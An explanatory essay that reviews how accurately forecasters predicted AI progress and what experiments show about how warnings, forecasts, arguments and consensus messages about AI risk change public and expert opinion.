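By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, where the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI models later achieved on three tests.

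| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups also underestimated AI progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

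The newer panel made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the leap was smaller than it looked. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

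Results like these favour the tournament's experts over its superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose a reader trusted both groups equally on AI beforehand. The experts gave the three test results between 2.2 and 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, multiplying the three ratios would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But all three measure the progress of language models, so a forecaster who underestimated one would probably underestimate the others. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only 2 or 3 to 1.

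Even the larger ratio applies only to forecasts of what AI can do, not to forecasts of whether people will keep control of it. Most sceptics in the 2023 project accepted that powerful AI would arrive this century, so faster progress is stronger evidence against their timelines than against their belief that killing everyone would remain difficult. It should still raise their estimates of the risk somewhat, because several expected danger only after 2100.

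There is little evidence that the scores have changed whom people trust. People already had other reasons for choosing whom to believe before the results. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* suggested favouring Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, because its members had probably thought about AI for longer and knew more about it. Todd's later comparison also ranked superforecasters below AI experts, but he did not measure whether readers then gave superforecasters less weight.

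The institute could test this by showing the accuracy results to a random half of its panel, then asking all members how much weight they give each group's forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether a side that is right about AI in 2030 should be trusted more about 2100. Participants could agree on an answer now, before they know which side it will favour.

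## Experiments that show people warnings, forecasts and arguments

The 2023 project on AI risk had only 22 participants and no control group. Other researchers have shown warnings about AI to thousands of people, usually with random assignment. But most of these people spent only minutes on the subject, and hardly any were experts.

### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

People who publish early dates for powerful AI sometimes hope that a close deadline will create urgency. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly dividing 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate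 their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said how far they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

Menon and Zhang found that forecasts with shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned, according to the abstract in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an announcement by Menon's university, UC Merced. When they pooled the three forecasts, readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any of the policies.

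A longer press release, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. (The release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract. The abstract is the safer guide.)

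Credibility may explain why only one of the three forecasts had a statistically significant effect, but the same pattern could arise if the date made no difference. With about 610 people in each group, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would reach significance about half the time. If all three forecasts had that effect, it wouldn't be surprising for only one result to be significant. The firmer finding is that moving the date 34 years earlier didn't increase alarm.

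The experiment was about jobs, so it can't show how people would react to an early date for extinction. It is also from March 2024, and AI has advanced so far since then that people might now find an early date much easier to believe.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. The experiments tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York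 Times, to keep the tone the same across groups.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that were still significant after the correction.

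| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

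The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, so the warnings may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check such results, and there the rating rose slightly. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could well be chance.

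These ratings are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or misinformation. But respondents could rate every danger highly. They didn't have to choose between dangers, as newspapers do with limited space and foundations do with limited money, and critics are worried about those choices.

### An hour with a persuasive speaker

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines a longer exposure than five headlines. It compares the answers of 89 people who filled in an anonymous questionnaire both before and after a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments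 to him, and then took questions from the audience for 13 minutes.

The main question was AI Impacts' general one about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". That makes the answers hard to compare with the researchers' 5 percent, because someone who expects governments to step in could give a much higher number under that assumption. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

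The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The abstract leads with the median, which rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people answered in ranges, so the median could only move by a whole range at a time, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Mean change (points) |
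|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts moved up, but ten is a small sample. If each expert had the same 22 percent chance of moving up as people who knew "a great deal", the chance that none of the ten would move up is about 8 percent (0.78^10). With the whole audience's 33 percent chance, it would be about 2 percent. The experts were therefore probably harder to move than the average attendee, but perhaps no harder than other well-read people.

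Kestin and Soares asked attendees about their prior familiarity only after the event. An attendee who had just heard several striking new arguments might say she had known only "a little" before. This could explain some of the link between being a newcomer and changing one's mind.

The event had no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, which explains why they started at 50 percent. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely if each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, the proportion they observed, than if upward and downward changes were equally likely. Random variation is therefore a very poor explanation, but the ratio would be the same if attendees had raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have played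 a part, although the polling was anonymous.

People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which the researchers took as a sign of real changes in belief. It may be, but an hour with a fluent speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and if they were mostly unconvinced, the reported average rise is too high. Assigning seats by lottery would have provided a control group.

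### Eleven short arguments

Soares could answer objections on the spot, and a small trial suggests that this matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 short arguments, and then estimated it again.

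At first, each argument came with counterarguments. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* follows the argument that highly competent AI systems with bad goals would come to control the future with several counterarguments, including that AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for people, and that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which nobody calls an existential risk. Of the 40 people who saw arguments with counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, often after saying that they found the argument fairly compelling.

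AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent did not change them. The average increase was only about 1.3 percentage points. Even the direction is uncertain, because if people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as the observed 100 to 75 would occur about 7 percent of the time.

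One of the 11 arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. Participants who answered with a slider changed their answers more in both directions than those who didn't, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

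The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. According to a reader's comment, it gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, which makes it the closest thing to a test of how the 5 percent figure affects the public. The reader guessed that people had moved towards that number. Participants in the polls started with a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent, so if that guess is right, the experts' figure would have lowered most people's estimates.

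Rethink Priorities also found that the public gave higher estimates than AI researchers do. If so, publishing the researchers' median should reassure people, and someone who trusts experts could reasonably lower their own estimate. But each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, so the expert-opinion argument could have come last by chance.

### Which messages people prefer

Raising someone's estimate of a risk doesn't necessarily get them to act on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

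Existential risk came last overall, behind jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. According to the abstract, it did worst in every demographic group, but in the paper's breakdown it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. It also measures what people say would move them, rather than actions such as signing petitions or writing letters. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

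Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want the public to demand regulation of AI. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier survey in five countries had led them to favour jobs and relationships as themes, so the message test confirmed what they expected. But the team also writes that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

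### What a scientific consensus does to opinion

None of these studies tested a message about how many AI researchers agree on a danger. The best comparison is climate change, where psychologists have spent more than a decade testing the message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind this message, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced and more worried, which then makes them support action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* reported evidence for each of these steps from an experiment on Americans.

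Većkalov and colleagues tested the same message in 27 countries, with about 3,500 people reading it and about 3,500 in a control group. The right-hand column gives each effect as the chance that a random reader of the message would score higher than a random member of the control group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance that a reader scores higher |
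|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the scientific consensus | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

Two earlier meta-analyses cited by Većkalov and colleagues, each pooling many experiments, found similar results. In one, consensus messages raised perceived consensus by 0.56 standard deviations, while their effects on beliefs and worry ranged from 0.09 to 0.12. The other covered a wider set of climate messages and found no effect on support for public action.

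The effect shrinks at each step. The effect on belief in human causation (0.10) was about a fifth of the effect on perceived consensus (0.47). If the effect on policy support were a fifth of that, it would be 0.02, which is what the experiment found, though an effect that small can't be distinguished from zero. In one of the vaccine experiments by Czarnek and Kossowska, a rise of about 10 percentage points in perceived consensus also hardly changed attitudes.

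Većkalov and colleagues also tested a stronger message, telling another group that 88 percent of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.23 standard deviations, but they were no more likely to consider climate change a crisis themselves than people who read the basic message. Both messages corrected estimates most among people who hadn't heard them before and people who had underestimated the agreement most.

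*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments with messages about scientific consensus on AI's benefits rather than its risks. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, through perceived consensus, favourable beliefs and hope. An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference in support between people who saw the message and people who didn't, because people who already like AI may both expect scientists to agree and support the research.

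### Why a median is not a consensus

The climate message gives the share of scientists who accept a single claim. The 5 percent figure is a median, or middle answer, which can be the same whether or not researchers agree. For example, if everyone in a field of 101 researchers puts the risk between 4 and 6 percent, the median could be 5. If 50 of them instead say 0, one says 5 and 50 say 90, the median is still 5, but there is no consensus.

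The actual answers in the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* vary widely. Grace and her colleagues remark that some of the strongest agreement was about how open the future is, which gives readers no particular conclusion to adopt.

A campaigner could produce something closer to the climate message by choosing a threshold and counting the researchers above it, but the message would depend on the threshold. In 2023, the answers to the general question supported both "most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe" and "most AI researchers put the chance below 10 percent." Field found that 77 percent of his respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That looks more like a consensus, although people who agree that researchers should be concerned can still give very different odds.

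Accurately reporting the disagreement could even lower people's estimates of how much experts agree, as a low figure for expert agreement did in an earlier experiment on climate change.

In one respect, AI researchers' opinions might persuade people more easily than climate scientists' do. Climate change is a partisan issue in many countries, and people may hold on to their side's view. But Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies.

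### From the public to AI researchers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows AI researchers the results of a survey of their colleagues and then measures their beliefs. Field's reading experiment comes closest, but it used short arguments and stories, which had no clear effect.

Comments from Field's respondents show how experts resist persuasion. Several objected that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay extrapolates from past trends in computing. One wrote that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that", and another compared the essay to Ray Kurzweil's predictions from Moore's law. Field thinks that such readers have robust worldviews and may be defensive. They may also have known enough to find faults that a member of the public would miss, such as a survey's 15 percent response rate.

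Experts also have more reason to rely on their own judgement. Suppose a shop assistant and an AI researcher both put the risk at 15 percent, then read that the median researcher puts it at 5 percent. If the shop assistant gives the survey four times as much weight as her own guess, her new estimate is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5, or 7 percent. If the researcher reverses those weights, her new estimate is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5, or 13 percent. Consensus messages are thought to work mostly through a mental shortcut, which *The gateway (mis)belief model* sums up as "consensus implies correctness". A researcher who knows how colleagues fill in questionnaires has less reason to use that shortcut.

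The climate messages corrected newcomers' estimates most, and the Harvard talk changed newcomers' views most. Many AI researchers have already heard the 5 percent figure, so telling them again would probably have little effect.

The effect of showing respondents earlier survey results could be too small for even a large survey to detect. If AI Impacts had shown the previous results to half of the 2,052 people in its latest round, the smallest effect it could reliably have detected would have been about 0.12 standard deviations. The climate message changed the public's beliefs by less than that.

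The comparison between experts and the public assumes that AI researchers are experts on extinction risk, but many of those in the 2023 survey had hardly thought about it. Climate scientists spend their careers on the subject of the 97 percent message, whereas someone who works on image compression may know little more about extinction risk than an interested member of the public. Results from the public may therefore be a fair guide to how a doctoral student new to the subject would respond, but a poor guide to how Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun would, since each has defended a position in public for years.
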